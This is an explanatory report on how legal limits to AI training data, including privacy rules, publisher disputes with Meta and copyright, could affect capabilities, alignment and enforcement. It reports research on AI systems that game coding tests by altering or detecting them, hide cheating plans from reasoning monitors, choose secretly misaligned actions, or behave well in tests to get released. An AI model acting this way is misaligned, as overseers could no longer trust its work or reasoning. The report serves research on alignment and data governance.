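In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable living person. It covers different material from copyright. For example, a list of a living person's symptoms is personal data even if it is too plain to be copyrighted. A novel whose author died last year is still in copyright, but it isn't the author's personal data. User chats and many scraped web pages contain a lot of personal data.

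A company needs a legal basis for using personal data, and two of the available ones matter most for training:

- **Consent** requires a clear, voluntary act of agreement, and people can withdraw it later. This is a form of opt-in.
- **Legitimate interest** lets the company proceed without asking. It has to show that its purpose is lawful, that it needs the data for that purpose, and that people's rights don't outweigh its interest. People can object, so in practice this works much like opt-out.

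Companies that train AI prefer to rely on legitimate interest. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board accepted that legitimate interest could justify AI training in some cases. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as health information.

Meta's plan to train on public posts from Facebook and Instagram tested how strictly regulators would apply the law. The posts resemble scraped works because people wrote them for one another rather than for a model, but they also resemble user data because Meta has them through people's use of its products. Euronews' *Meta banned from using data in Brazil for AI training* (2024) reports that Meta paused the plan in Europe in 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. Meta complained that without local data it could offer Europeans only a second-rate assistant, and delayed the assistant's launch there.

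In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta's plan, and the company began training on the posts a few days later. Regulators had delayed the training by about eleven months. Meta launched Llama 4 during the delay, so the lack of these posts held back a European product but evidently didn't prevent the company from releasing new models.

Brazil's privacy authority went further in July 2024 and ordered Meta to stop training on users' posts, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about €8,300) for each day it failed to comply. The authority objected that Meta had told people too little and made it too hard to refuse, not to opt-outs as such. Meta responded by suspending its generative AI tools in the country (Reuters, *Meta decides to suspend its generative AI tools in Brazil*, 2024). The authority lifted its order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to inform people properly and make objecting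 easier.

Both disputes ended with Meta training on posts unless people objected. A strong limit would require people to opt in, but European law may be moving the other way. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR to confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop AI, as long as people have an unconditional right to object.

### The 2026 orders concern journalism

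Courts in Norway and Brazil ruled against Meta in the autumn of 2026 over its terms of service. The plaintiffs were media groups trying to protect their journalism, so these were not privacy decisions. The Rio Times' *Meta AI and News* (2026) distinguishes the new Brazilian case, about published works, from the country's 2024 case, about personal data.

The dispute began in October, when Meta previewed new terms for businesses that use Facebook and Instagram. According to Search Engine Journal's *Meta Paused Its New Business Terms* (2026), the first version let Meta's software read any website tied to a business and use the content to develop and train its products. A newspaper with a Facebook page would have had to accept this or stop using Meta for business. Meta soon removed "train" and limited the use to advertising and business products, but it kept "develop".

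After ten Norwegian media groups went to court, an Oslo judge barred Meta on 28 October from applying the terms until a final decision on their legality. Swissinfo's *Tribunal da Noruega bloqueia temporariamente novos termos de uso da Meta* reports that the court feared the groups would lose control of editorial content built up over many years. The court issued the order urgently, without hearing Meta. The Rio Times' *Norway's Meta Order and What It Covers* (2026) reports that, according to the Norwegian publishers' trade body, the court also found that Meta dominates its market and that the terms are unreasonable.

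On 3 November a judge in São Paulo ordered Meta to stop collecting content for AI training from outlets in three Brazilian press associations. AFP's *Court orders Meta to halt training on Brazilian media content* reports a fine of 1 million reais a day for disobeying, 20 times the fine in the 2024 privacy case. The judge objected to making publishers hand over copyrighted works for free to stay on the platforms where people find news. Mediafax's *Justiția din Brazilia interzice companiei Meta să folosească articole de presă* reports that the judge also barred Meta from reducing the distribution of outlets that refuse. Meta's spokesman had said earlier that the company wanted accurate information about products sold on other websites and wasn't trying to take journalism for AI training.

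Both orders are temporary. Meta paused the terms on 5 November, and its *Our Approach to Updating Our Commercial Terms of Service* (2026) says the company will consult publishers and regulators about a revised version in early 2027. But Search Engine Journal's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (2026) points out that Meta's existing advertising terms, dated August 2025, already let it crawl advertisers' websites for purposes that include "research and training".

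The case matters for scraped works because Meta was seeking permission to use them the way companies usually get permission to use chats, through terms that hardly anyone reads. A lawyer explains in The Legal 500's *I Almost Told The Reporter There Was Nothing Here* (2026) that if a business has agreed by contract to let Meta use its content, Meta doesn't need to argue that training is fair use. A law that required a licence for every work would need to specify whether such a clause counts as one. If it counted, the companies that own the largest platforms could obtain many licences without paying.

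### A stock of works and a flow of feedback

Scraped works are mostly a stock that developers can reuse. A chemistry textbook from 2015 is still useful for learning chemistry, and a developer that copied it years ago can use it to train every future model.

User data loses value much faster than scraped works do because people's requests change. Singh and colleagues found that Russian made up 1 percent of Chatbot Arena's requests in April 2023 and 15.7 percent by December 2024. Only 7.3 percent of the requests from that December reappeared word for word in January. Complaints about an old model are also a poor guide to the mistakes of a new one. Jackson and colleagues want nearly all of Composer's feedback to concern the version they are training, which is one reason they work in five-hour cycles.

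A rule that stopped developers from collecting user data would therefore interrupt Cursor's live training within hours. It would take longer to affect a chatbot, whose developer could use old conversations and existing reward models for a while. Complying would also be much cheaper than giving up scraped works, because the developer could keep its base model and change only its later training.

The developer's loss would depend on how many people agreed to share their data. Suppose a chatbot has 300 million users who each have five conversations a week, and 2 percent of them opt in. The developer would still collect 30 million conversations a week, about 2,000 times as many as the 14,000 that improved all four scores in the WildChat experiment. It could probably do nearly all of its ordinary fine-tuning with these.

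Live training would suffer more, because Jackson and colleagues need large batches of data to distinguish improvement from noise. If a tenth of Cursor's customers opted in, collecting the same amount would take ten times as long, and a five-hour cycle could stretch to two days. The company would also learn less about unusual work, because a task that 50 customers attempt in a week might yield only five examples.

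The people who opt in may differ from those who don't. Hobbyists have little to hide, while doctors and lawyers have professional reasons to refuse, so a model could get better at hobby projects but stay mediocre at the work where mistakes are most serious. A developer could partly correct this by paying professionals for their records. Recruiting the lonely or gullible users whom Williams and colleagues worried about would be harder. Without them, there would be no ratings from them to exploit, but the developer would also have fewer examples of how its model treats them.

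## Would data limits make models easier or harder to align?

Developers can make a model safer by choosing its training text for its content. Copyright rules restrict text based on who owns it, and privacy rules based on whom it describes, so any safety benefit from either would be accidental. A restricted model is likely to have the outlook of someone from a century ago, as Barnett feared, only if developers can legally use only old text. A harsh limit could also make developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which sometimes teaches models to cheat and can make their reasoning harder to read.

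### The model from 1930

The model Barnett imagined now more or less exists. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text published before 1931. Its 260 billion training tokens came from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. Willison (2026) points out in *Introducing talkie* that all the text behind the base model is out of copyright in the United States, where the cutoff is now 1 January 1931.

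Talkie's answers are about as dated as Barnett expected. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports answers in which a second world war is unlikely and 2026 is a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. Talkie is also a weak model. It scored 49.8 percent on HellaSwag, the test of everyday events, about the same as a 2019 model an eighth of its size, while a modern model with 4 billion parameters scored 65.9 percent.

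Outdated values are a greater worry than outdated facts, which are fairly easy to correct. *Wieszcz-XIX* is a family of small models trained on Polish text from before 1918. When prompted with a period phrase meaning "the Jewish question in Galicia", one model wrote about the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock villain of the time, and a larger one invented population figures about foreign Jews. When given a neutral newspaper opening, the larger model wrote a birth notice. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) cautions that the first prompt named the topic. These samples show that a user can easily draw out the prejudices of the period, but not how often they would appear unprompted.

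In *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), 240 people chatted with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and then predicted whether that model would call various morally contested situations good, bad or neither. People tend to believe that earlier generations were more moral than their own. This belief weakened more among those who used talkie, presumably because they found its moral judgements worse than they had expected. But the experiment measured the participants' opinions, and Yakura and colleagues warn that a model like talkie can't establish what people in 1930 believed.

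Later training could probably remove much of the old outlook. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) wanted to prevent this in *A Language Model from 1913*, for which they pretrained a model on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books. Ordinary fine-tuning examples would have brought back modern language and attitudes even if they mentioned no modern facts, so the team built every answer from the words of an old source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". A fairly small amount of new writing seems to change a model's manner a good deal, which is a problem for historians but reassuring for a company that wants a modern assistant. Nobody has shown that such training changes a model's values as easily.

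### What open-licence text leaves out

Barnett's comparison fits a model trained only on very old works. A law that allowed open-licence text would leave a lot of newer material available, so a model trained on the Common Pile would know about vaccines, smartphones and the Second World War.

The model could still learn an odd picture of people. Modern novels are in copyright, and most people who write online about their marriages and friendships never attach a licence, so much of the remaining text about private life would come from old books. The model might combine physics from 2023 with ideas about marriage from 1890. A model trained on KL3M, which is mostly company filings, would learn an even odder picture of people.

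This supports Barnett's worry less than Quintin Pope's, which is that models would learn their values from too few people. A licence requirement would remove ordinary people's writing most thoroughly. The argument is plausible, but no one seems to have published a test of the values of a model trained on modern open-licence text. Such a test would take little work, because the Comma models are public and so are several large sets of questions about AI conduct.

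Modern text has moral blind spots too, so a model trained on everything written online today isn't a neutral standard for judging one trained on restricted data. *ProgressGym* (Yang, 2024) offers 18 models built from nine centuries of text, so that researchers can study how values change and design alignment methods that don't preserve today's mistakes.

### Removing dangerous biology

The best evidence that training on less text can make a model safer comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to stop people from misusing open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Developers usually teach such models to refuse dangerous requests, but a few hundred steps of further fine-tuning can undo this. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material at all.

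Researchers had a language model list key terms from about 24,000 documents on biology with both peaceful and military uses. A simple program then searched the training text for those terms. The stricter filter deleted every document containing two or more of the terms, which removed 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. A gentler version used a small classifier to review the flagged documents in the final phase of training, and deleted about half as many from that phase. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training.

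O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters, and tested their knowledge related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46 percent right on the standard version of the test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than guessing on the harder version, and their general abilities showed no clear decline.

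The filtered models also resisted retraining. After O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology, the filtered models still had much less knowledge of it than the unfiltered model. But they answered well when the team put the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, so an agent that can search the web could make up for much of the missing knowledge. The team reduced this weakness by adding a safeguard that scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, but no defence they tried worked against retraining and supplied documents together.

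Filtering had a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), in which Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a model from scratch on the rest. The model scored 30.8 percent on questions about dangerous knowledge, compared with 33.7 percent without the filter. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the filter cut the margin above chance by a third. The score without the filter was already not far above chance, which makes it hard to predict the effect on a frontier model. Scores for code, prose and general knowledge didn't fall significantly.

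Choosing text by content is difficult even for a company that tries hard. Chen and colleagues tested a filter in which a stronger model rechecked documents flagged by a smaller one. The stronger model had done best on artificial examples, but the combined filter slightly raised the score on dangerous material.

Both experiments make models harder to misuse, which isn't quite the same as making them better aligned. A model without knowledge of virology may still act in ways its developers don't want.

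### Stories about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested alignment more directly. Web text contains many descriptions of AI systems that lie, seize power or refuse to shut down. A model asked to act as an AI assistant may use these descriptions to predict how an AI assistant behaves. Tice and colleagues call the result self-fulfilling misalignment.

Researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the text about AI. For one model, they used ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents that discussed AI or described menacing non-human minds, about 9 percent of the data. For the other two, they added machine-written documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices, which made up roughly 1 percent of the data. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

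The team then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before fine-tuning. The second set of questions covered subjects the team had not written any documents about.

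| Training text | Misaligned choices, subjects covered by the new documents | Misaligned choices, other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 percent | 40 percent |
| Text about AI removed | 31 percent | 22 percent |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51 percent | 40 percent |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9 percent | 6 percent |

Choosing at random would score 50 percent, so the model trained on ordinary web text only slightly preferred good behaviour. The extra stories of bad behaviour made little difference. Adding examples of good behaviour had by far the largest effect, much larger than deleting discussion of AI.

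The difference persisted after fine-tuning and training on preference data. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with good examples. The team got most of the benefit even when it added the documents only near the end of pretraining. Adding the documents lowered average scores on general tests by 2 to 4 points.

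These results are impressive for an inexpensive method, but as Tice and colleagues acknowledge, picking the nicer of two options in a short quiz is much easier than behaving well through a long task. They also didn't use reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which is a large part of how companies now train their leading models.

### When toxic text helps

Removing bad text can also backfire. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter model on clean web pages plus different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. They added the 4chan text without reducing the amount of clean text.

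They then tried to make each model less toxic. One method was training on preference data. Another was steering, in which they found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushed the activity the other way while the model wrote. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 for each model's writing, where lower is better.

| Correction | Clean text only | 10 percent from 4chan |
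|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Preference data | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan posts made the uncorrected model worse and the corrected ones much better. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more examples of abuse represents it more distinctly. In their account, when a model is trained on few such examples, its direction for toxicity overlaps with directions for unrelated things, so steering against toxicity also damages ordinary writing. Weak steering of the 4chan model produced less toxic text than strong steering of the clean model and did less harm to the model's general ability to predict text. Strong steering harmed that ability considerably in both models. Steering became less effective when the share of 4chan posts rose above 10 percent.

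This is consistent with the biology result. A model can't reproduce a laboratory method it has never encountered, but it can form an insult from common words, so removing insults from its training text doesn't remove the ability. It may only make insults harder for the model to recognise. Tice and colleagues similarly found that, after fine-tuning, a model trained with extra stories of misbehaving AI made fewer misaligned choices than one trained on ordinary web text. Both studies used small models, and 4chan is an extreme source, so the 10 percent figure shouldn't be used as a guide for frontier models.

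### Should models learn about alignment research?

*The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) proposes leaving research on these subjects out of the training data, to make it harder for a model with harmful aims of its own to get released by behaving well in tests. Such a model would need to know that it is in training, how training works, what its overseers are looking for and how to tell a test from real use. If the developers examine its internal activity, it would also need some idea of how they do that. Most of this information is in published research.

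The essay suggests removing LessWrong, its sister site the Alignment Forum and most machine learning papers, which would eliminate about 80 percent of the relevant material by the essay's guess. Developers could do this on their own or by agreement. One objection is that a model that has never read about alignment would be a poor assistant to the many researchers who want AI to help with it. The essay's proposed solution is to train the model without this text, check that it is safe, and only then fine-tune it on alignment research. Developers would still keep their exact test procedures secret from the model.

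That sequence is sensible, but it depends on tests good enough to establish that the first model is safe. The filter also looks less attractive than it did in 2023. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked better than deleting discussion of AI, and that doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. Their examples often described an AI that considered a harmful action and decided against it, and filtering out all text about such situations would remove those examples too. An agent with web access could also read the missing research online, just as the filtered biology models could use a paper in the prompt.

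The case for removing text from training data is stronger for narrow technical details, such as how developers monitor a model's reasoning. Very little text covers these details, and a model can help with most alignment research without knowing them. Chen and colleagues likewise suggest removing papers that describe effective strategies for misbehaviour.

### Data for the researchers themselves

Barnett also worried that alignment researchers would lose access to data they need. *Preparing for AI assisted alignment research we need data* argues that a model meant to help with alignment should learn from records of people doing the research as well as from finished papers. Copyright is hardly an obstacle to using this material, because the researchers own most of it and could agree to share it.

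Copyright would be a bigger problem for the filtering experiments. O'Brien and colleagues and Tice and colleagues all pretrained on DCLM, a public collection of web pages, and Li and colleagues used web pages and forum posts. Very few of the people who wrote this text had licensed it, so a strong limit that also covered research would have prevented all three teams from working as they did.

Researchers could still answer most of these questions. The Common Pile is nearly as large as the 500 billion tokens that the two larger projects used for pretraining, so researchers could repeat the biology and AI experiments on open-licence text. Experiments with abusive forum posts would be harder to repeat, because nobody is likely to license the posts. A research exception like the European Union's would solve this. Losing access would therefore be a real but manageable problem for work on small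 models. It would be a bigger problem for researchers testing whether the results hold in larger models, for which there is too little open-licence text.

### Content and ownership

Three experiments removed similar amounts of text and had very different effects:

| What the filter removed | Basis for choosing | Share removed | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites closed to AI crawlers (Fan and colleagues) | Owner's wishes | 8 percent of tokens | No clear change in average scores |
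| Biology relevant to weapons (O'Brien and colleagues) | Content | 8.4 percent of documents | Near-guessing on the harder test of dangerous knowledge |
| Discussion of AI (Tice and colleagues) | Content | 9 percent of data | Misaligned choices down from 45 to 31 percent |

The content filters had targeted effects because their designers chose what the model shouldn't learn and searched for it. Opt-outs depend on whether a site's owner objects to AI companies. In the Fan study, honouring opt-outs made the model worse at rejecting false claims.

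Who owns a text has little to do with how dangerous it is to train on. Many virology papers have an open licence, often because the funder required it, so even the strictest copyright rule would leave them in the training data. A privacy rule might remove a patient's list of symptoms but keep a paper on making a virus spread more easily. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which robots wipe out nearly all of humanity, is out of copyright in the United States, but a developer would need a licence for a recent novel about a robot that looks after children.

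A strong limit would remove so much text that some harmful material would surely go too, including most of 4chan and many gloomy posts about AI. But the useful measure is the harmful share of the text that remains. The share about deceptive AI could even rise, because open-licence collections contain a lot of recent research. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* says that filters for copyrighted text have "little bearing on safety", which is roughly right.

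The most effective measure in these experiments was to add about 5.5 billion tokens of machine-written stories, as Tice and colleagues did. A developer could do the same with or without a copyright limit on scraped works, unless the limit also prohibited training on text from the models that write the stories.

A strong limit could make filtering by content less attractive. A company with plenty of text can replace 9 percent of it with other pages at almost no loss, but a company left with 0.15 trillion tokens has no replacements. Under the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, removing 9 percent of those tokens would reduce its effective compute by about another sixth. Competitive companies might therefore decide to keep virology text that they would otherwise filter out.

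Governments that want safer training data could instead regulate its content directly. Hausenloy and colleagues propose automatically filtering malicious material from pretraining and fine-tuning data and requiring reports on datasets. Unlike a copyright rule, these measures wouldn't slow frontier development much, so they would do little for people who mainly want more time.

### From imitation to reinforcement learning

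A limit might also affect alignment by changing how developers train models. In 2022 some forum members argued that models trained to predict human text were safer than agents trained purely by reinforcement learning, and that a shortage of text would push developers towards reinforcement learning. A text predictor learns by copying what people write, so it picks up human concepts and ordinary ways of explaining things. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns the reward, whether or not a person would do it or understand it.

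MuZero, a Google DeepMind program from 2019, is an example of the second kind. It mastered Go and chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. It never learned a human language, so nobody can read its reasons for a move in plain words. That is harmless in a board game, but it would be alarming in a system that learned to run a company the same way.

Others replied that models trained only by reinforcement learning wouldn't soon catch up with models trained on text, even if the law restricted text data. They were right, because an agent that had learned nothing from human text would almost never fix a large program by chance, so there would be almost no successes to reward.

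Developers already pretrain models on text and then use a great deal of reinforcement learning, and they moved in this direction while most of the web was still freely available. A data limit would increase the share of a model's abilities that comes from rewards, rather than replace one kind of AI with the other. The important question is how much harder to align models would be if that share were somewhat larger.

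The present mixture already causes trouble. In 2025 developers reported models that passed coding tests by altering the tests or by writing code that detected them. Tice and colleagues cite 2025 work in which narrow bad habits spread into broader misbehaviour under realistic training. They tried to prevent this kind of spread by adding good examples to pretraining, but it didn't work.

A weaker base model could make cheating more common. In the calendar task from earlier, 4 of 64 attempts pass. Suppose three of them fix the leap years properly and one recognises the dates in the tests. Training rewards all four equally, so a quarter of the rewarded attempts are cheats. If a model with less training text manages only one proper fix but still finds the cheat, half of the rewarded attempts are cheats, and training will push it towards cheating more strongly. These numbers are invented. A weaker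 model might also be worse at finding cheats, but recognising a few dates is usually easier than handling leap years correctly.

However, open-licence text covers code well, so a restricted model would lose the least skill in programming, where developers use reinforcement learning most. The problem would be worse in fields such as office work, where models depend more on unlicensed text and cheating is harder to detect.

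Heavier use of rewards could also make models harder to supervise. Many leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers or other models read it to catch bad intentions. The reasoning is readable mainly because the model learned to reason from human text. A reward that depends only on the final answer doesn't favour clear reasoning over shorthand that people can't follow.

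In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that an early version of R1, trained with reinforcement learning but no fine-tuning on examples, wrote reasoning that mixed languages and was hard to follow. The company made the reasoning more readable by first fine-tuning the model on thousands of readable examples and by rewarding it for staying in one language. A developer under data limits could easily pay people to write that many examples, so a shortage of scraped text needn't make reasoning unreadable.

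A model's reasoning can also be readable but misleading. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to leave out the plans and kept cheating. Training on more human-written text wouldn't solve this problem, since it comes from what the developer rewards.

The size of the shift would depend on how strict the limit was. A developer left with 1.5 trillion tokens would lose too little in pretraining to have much reason to overhaul its training method. With 0.15 trillion tokens, it would look for any other way to give the model skills. Even then, developers would probably start by rewriting the remaining text, which is cheaper than building thousands of new tasks.

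The evidence for this route is therefore indirect. It shows that reinforcement learning can lead models to cheat and make their reasoning harder to follow, but not that a model trained on less text and with more reinforcement learning is more dangerous than an equally capable model trained on more text and with less reinforcement learning. Researchers could test this on a small scale by training two models to the same coding score, one with more text and the other with more reinforcement learning, and comparing how often each cheats.

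## Could a strong limit be enforced, and who would gain from it?

A government could probably enforce a strong limit against a large company by putting inspectors inside it. Testing finished models from outside wouldn't work, because the tests miss most of what they look for and can lead to false accusations against developers. The limit would protect today's leading companies if it exempted their existing models. American companies would probably lose their lead over China only if the limit removed nearly all of their training text.

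### Two hard drives

Ten trillion tokens of plain text take up about 40 terabytes, which fits on two large hard drives. A 10-gigabit connection could send the text to another country in about nine hours. A company that deletes its dataset in front of an inspector may have kept a copy elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues add that people can encrypt data or move it through covert channels. A developer can also generate synthetic data in secret, with no publisher or vendor for a regulator to question.

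An inspector can't learn much about the training data from the finished model's weights either. There are billions of them, and training on one document changes most of them very slightly. No weight contains a record of the documents that changed it, so the inspector has to rely on the developer's records or draw conclusions from how the model behaves.

### Asking the developer

The easiest check is to make developers report what data they used. The European Union requires summaries of training data, but these describe sources in broad terms. Hausenloy and colleagues want developers of models above a certain size, and their vendors, to show their pretraining and fine-tuning datasets to an outside evaluator.

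*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a developer can lie in such a report. But many engineers at a large company know what goes into its models, and any of them could report a lie. Dagher notes that the US already pays bounties of 10 to 30 percent, from a $300 million pool, to people who report violations of certain national security rules. A similar reward would probably do more to make a data limit effective than any test on the model.

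Even with an honest report, the evaluator would have to check whether someone with the right to license each work had done so, and a web collection can hold billions of pages.

### Planting evidence

Owners can make their text easier to trace by adding something to it before they publish. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number, one of a billion possible, to each article. The site later measures the probability the model assigns to each possible number at that point in the article, and ranks the numbers by probability. If the developer never used the article, the real number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the top million.

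If there are M possible numbers and the top k places count as a hit, the chance of a false accusation is at most k/M. The site doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model. But a developer can delete odd strings of digits, and a model trained on a number only once may not learn it well enough for the test to work.

A subtler marker is harder to delete. In *Perturb Your Data*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2025) have a language model paraphrase each text several times, then publish a paraphrase that is about as predictable as the original, as measured by a separate scoring model. To check later whether a suspect model was trained on the text, they compare its probabilities with the scoring model's. They report that this works even when the marked text makes up less than 0.001 percent of the training data. The method might suit product descriptions, but few novelists would let software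 reword their books.

Hausenloy and colleagues propose markers for a different purpose, keeping dangerous material out of training data. Owners would register their markers with a regulator, which would privately give developers the list and tell them to leave out any document that contains a marker. This would help careful developers obey the rule, but a dishonest developer could use the list to delete the markers and keep the documents. No kind of marker can protect text that developers copied before the owner added the marker.

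### Testing for text the model has seen

For unmarked text, researchers use membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether its developer trained it on a particular document. Models usually predict text slightly better if they were trained on it, but it is hard to know how well a model would have predicted the document without that training.

Zhang and colleagues argue that outsiders can't know this for a commercial model, because they would need to train the same model again without the document. Many researchers instead compare older documents with ones published after the training data ends, but the newer documents may be harder to predict simply because they discuss new events. Rosenblat and colleagues' test of O'Reilly books has this weakness. They partly addressed it by also testing GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model with the same training cutoff as GPT-4o. It did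 about equally well on old and new books, which suggests that the newer ones weren't harder.

Authors might avoid the difference in dates by comparing a published chapter with an unpublished draft. Zhang and colleagues object that publication itself changes the comparison, because reviewers quote the published chapter and readers discuss it. A model can learn material from the chapter through those reviews and discussions, even if its developer never copied the book.

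Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the 50-billion-token midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, an earlier Allen Institute model, with thousands of new documents inserted. They chose each document by coin flip from a pair of similar ones. The Allen Institute had already released a model trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions, so the team could compare the two models, which outsiders normally can't do.

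Even with this advantage, their main test identified only 3.8 percent of the documents the model had seen once, when set to wrongly flag 1 percent of those it had not seen. Suppose an inspector tests 100,000 documents, of which the developer used 200. The test would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 1,000. A refined version identified 8.8 percent of the documents seen once. Short, formulaic text was easier to identify, and the main test found about half of the Stack Exchange posts when given a separate threshold for that site.

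Text is also easier to detect when the model has seen it repeatedly. The test detected 79 percent of research papers that the model had seen eight times, although this figure comes from only about 100 pairs. A popular song that appears all over the web is therefore much easier to trace than an obscure blog post.

A regulator enforcing a strong limit would mostly want to know whether a developer had used a whole collection, and Banaei and colleagues had much better results on that question. With the near-twin and 13 matched pairs, they had an 80 percent chance of detecting the use. With a version of the model from before midtraining instead, they needed 87 pairs, and tests that used no comparison model did little better than guessing. Papers from arXiv, a research archive, also became easier to predict when the model had trained on other arXiv papers. That effect was larger than the effect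 of training on the paper itself, so a careless owner could wrongly accuse a developer that had only used similar work.

Rewriting the training text can defeat these tests. In *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles that another model had rewritten in a lyrical style. Standard tests detected training on the original articles almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell close to chance when the team trained on the rewritten versions. The team partly restored detection by guessing the style and rewriting its queries to match. Developers already rewrite text because training on the result improves their models, so they could hide its source without intending to.

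User data may be easier to detect. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that under rigorous conditions these tests do no better than guessing on pretraining data, but work much better on data used for fine-tuning. A user who suspects a company trained on private chats might therefore get stronger evidence than a blogger could.

### Proving what went into a model

An inspector with access to the training run can do much better. Under the method of Choi and colleagues, the developer hands over its data, its code and the copies of the model that it saved during training. The inspector then makes three main checks:

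- **Order.** A mathematical fingerprint of the dataset determines both the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one document changes the whole order, which makes it very hard to invent a false history afterwards.
- **Memory.** A model remembers text best just after training on it. The inspector tests a small sample from each stretch of training to see whether the saved copies show this pattern.
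- **Repetition.** The inspector retrains a few suspicious stretches and checks that the weights come out nearly the same.

The first two checks use about 1.3 percent of the original training compute, and retraining takes more. In experiments with small models, Choi and colleagues caught a developer that had secretly added 5 percent more data to one stretch of training. But the method can miss modest additions at a few points in training, and they say it can't yet detect copyright violations. A strong limit would be slightly easier to check, because a developer would have to secretly add trillions of tokens to escape most of its effect.

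The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance. It shows which text the developer used but not where that text came from. If a model had rewritten a pirated textbook, the inspector would see only the new version.

Developers would be reluctant to hand over so many secrets. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests running the checks on a neutral computing cluster that both sides accept and that reports only whether the developer passed. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a public trust that would supply data to developers and check that they used nothing else. Repeating the whole training run would be the surest check, but it would cost as much as the original, so the trust would have to choose which parts to repeat.

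### Why chips are easier

Computing hardware is harder to hide than data, because a government can count chips as they leave the factory, while nobody counts copies of a dataset. Hausenloy and colleagues, citing 2024 work by Sastry and others, describe compute as easy to measure and dependent on a highly centralised supply chain. Limits on chips also have weaknesses, because inspectors can't yet reliably monitor how a company uses its chips, and as algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models under any fixed compute threshold.

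AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 proposal from a group that forecasts AI progress, would mostly limit how companies use their chips. In its simplest version, companies stop all frontier training and use their chips only to serve outside customers. In another version, they spend at least 70 percent of their compute on customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish, which leaves 5 percent for improving capabilities. Other options in the proposal are to limit companies to models at least nine months old for AI research, and to cap the risk each company may create.

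The proposal mentions data only in two rules that close loopholes. Companies couldn't buy AI-generated data from outsiders, and they couldn't train on customer data or other records of customers' use. Otherwise, a company could count a job as customer service and then train on the results. The second rule is stricter than opt-in because it applies even to customers who would agree. The proposal has no rule about scraped works, so people who designed a slowdown to reduce the risk of catastrophe apparently saw little use for one.

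AI Futures Project would rely on auditors with extensive access inside each company. They could inspect datasets as well as chips, which would make a data limit much easier to enforce against a company that is trying to obey the law. A secret project would still be a problem, because its forbidden text would be much easier to hide than the large data centre it would need to train a frontier model.

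### What happens to existing models?

A new limit could apply only to text that developers collect in future, or it could also require them to delete their existing datasets and even the models they trained on them. Anthropic's settlement with authors requires it to delete only the pirated files and copies made from them. But in 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face-recognition models it had developed using its customers' photos.

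Everalbum was a small company, and few people missed its models. Deleting every leading chatbot would disrupt millions of businesses, so a legislature would be much more likely to exempt those chatbots. It also couldn't recall open-weight models, because people all over the world have downloaded copies.

An exemption for existing models would protect the current leaders. Suppose the limit leaves 0.15 trillion tokens. A company with an old base model trained on 20 trillion tokens could keep improving it with reinforcement learning, while a new company starting from scratch would work as if it had 29 times less compute. If the limit left 1.5 trillion tokens, the new company would work as if it had only 1.4 times less.

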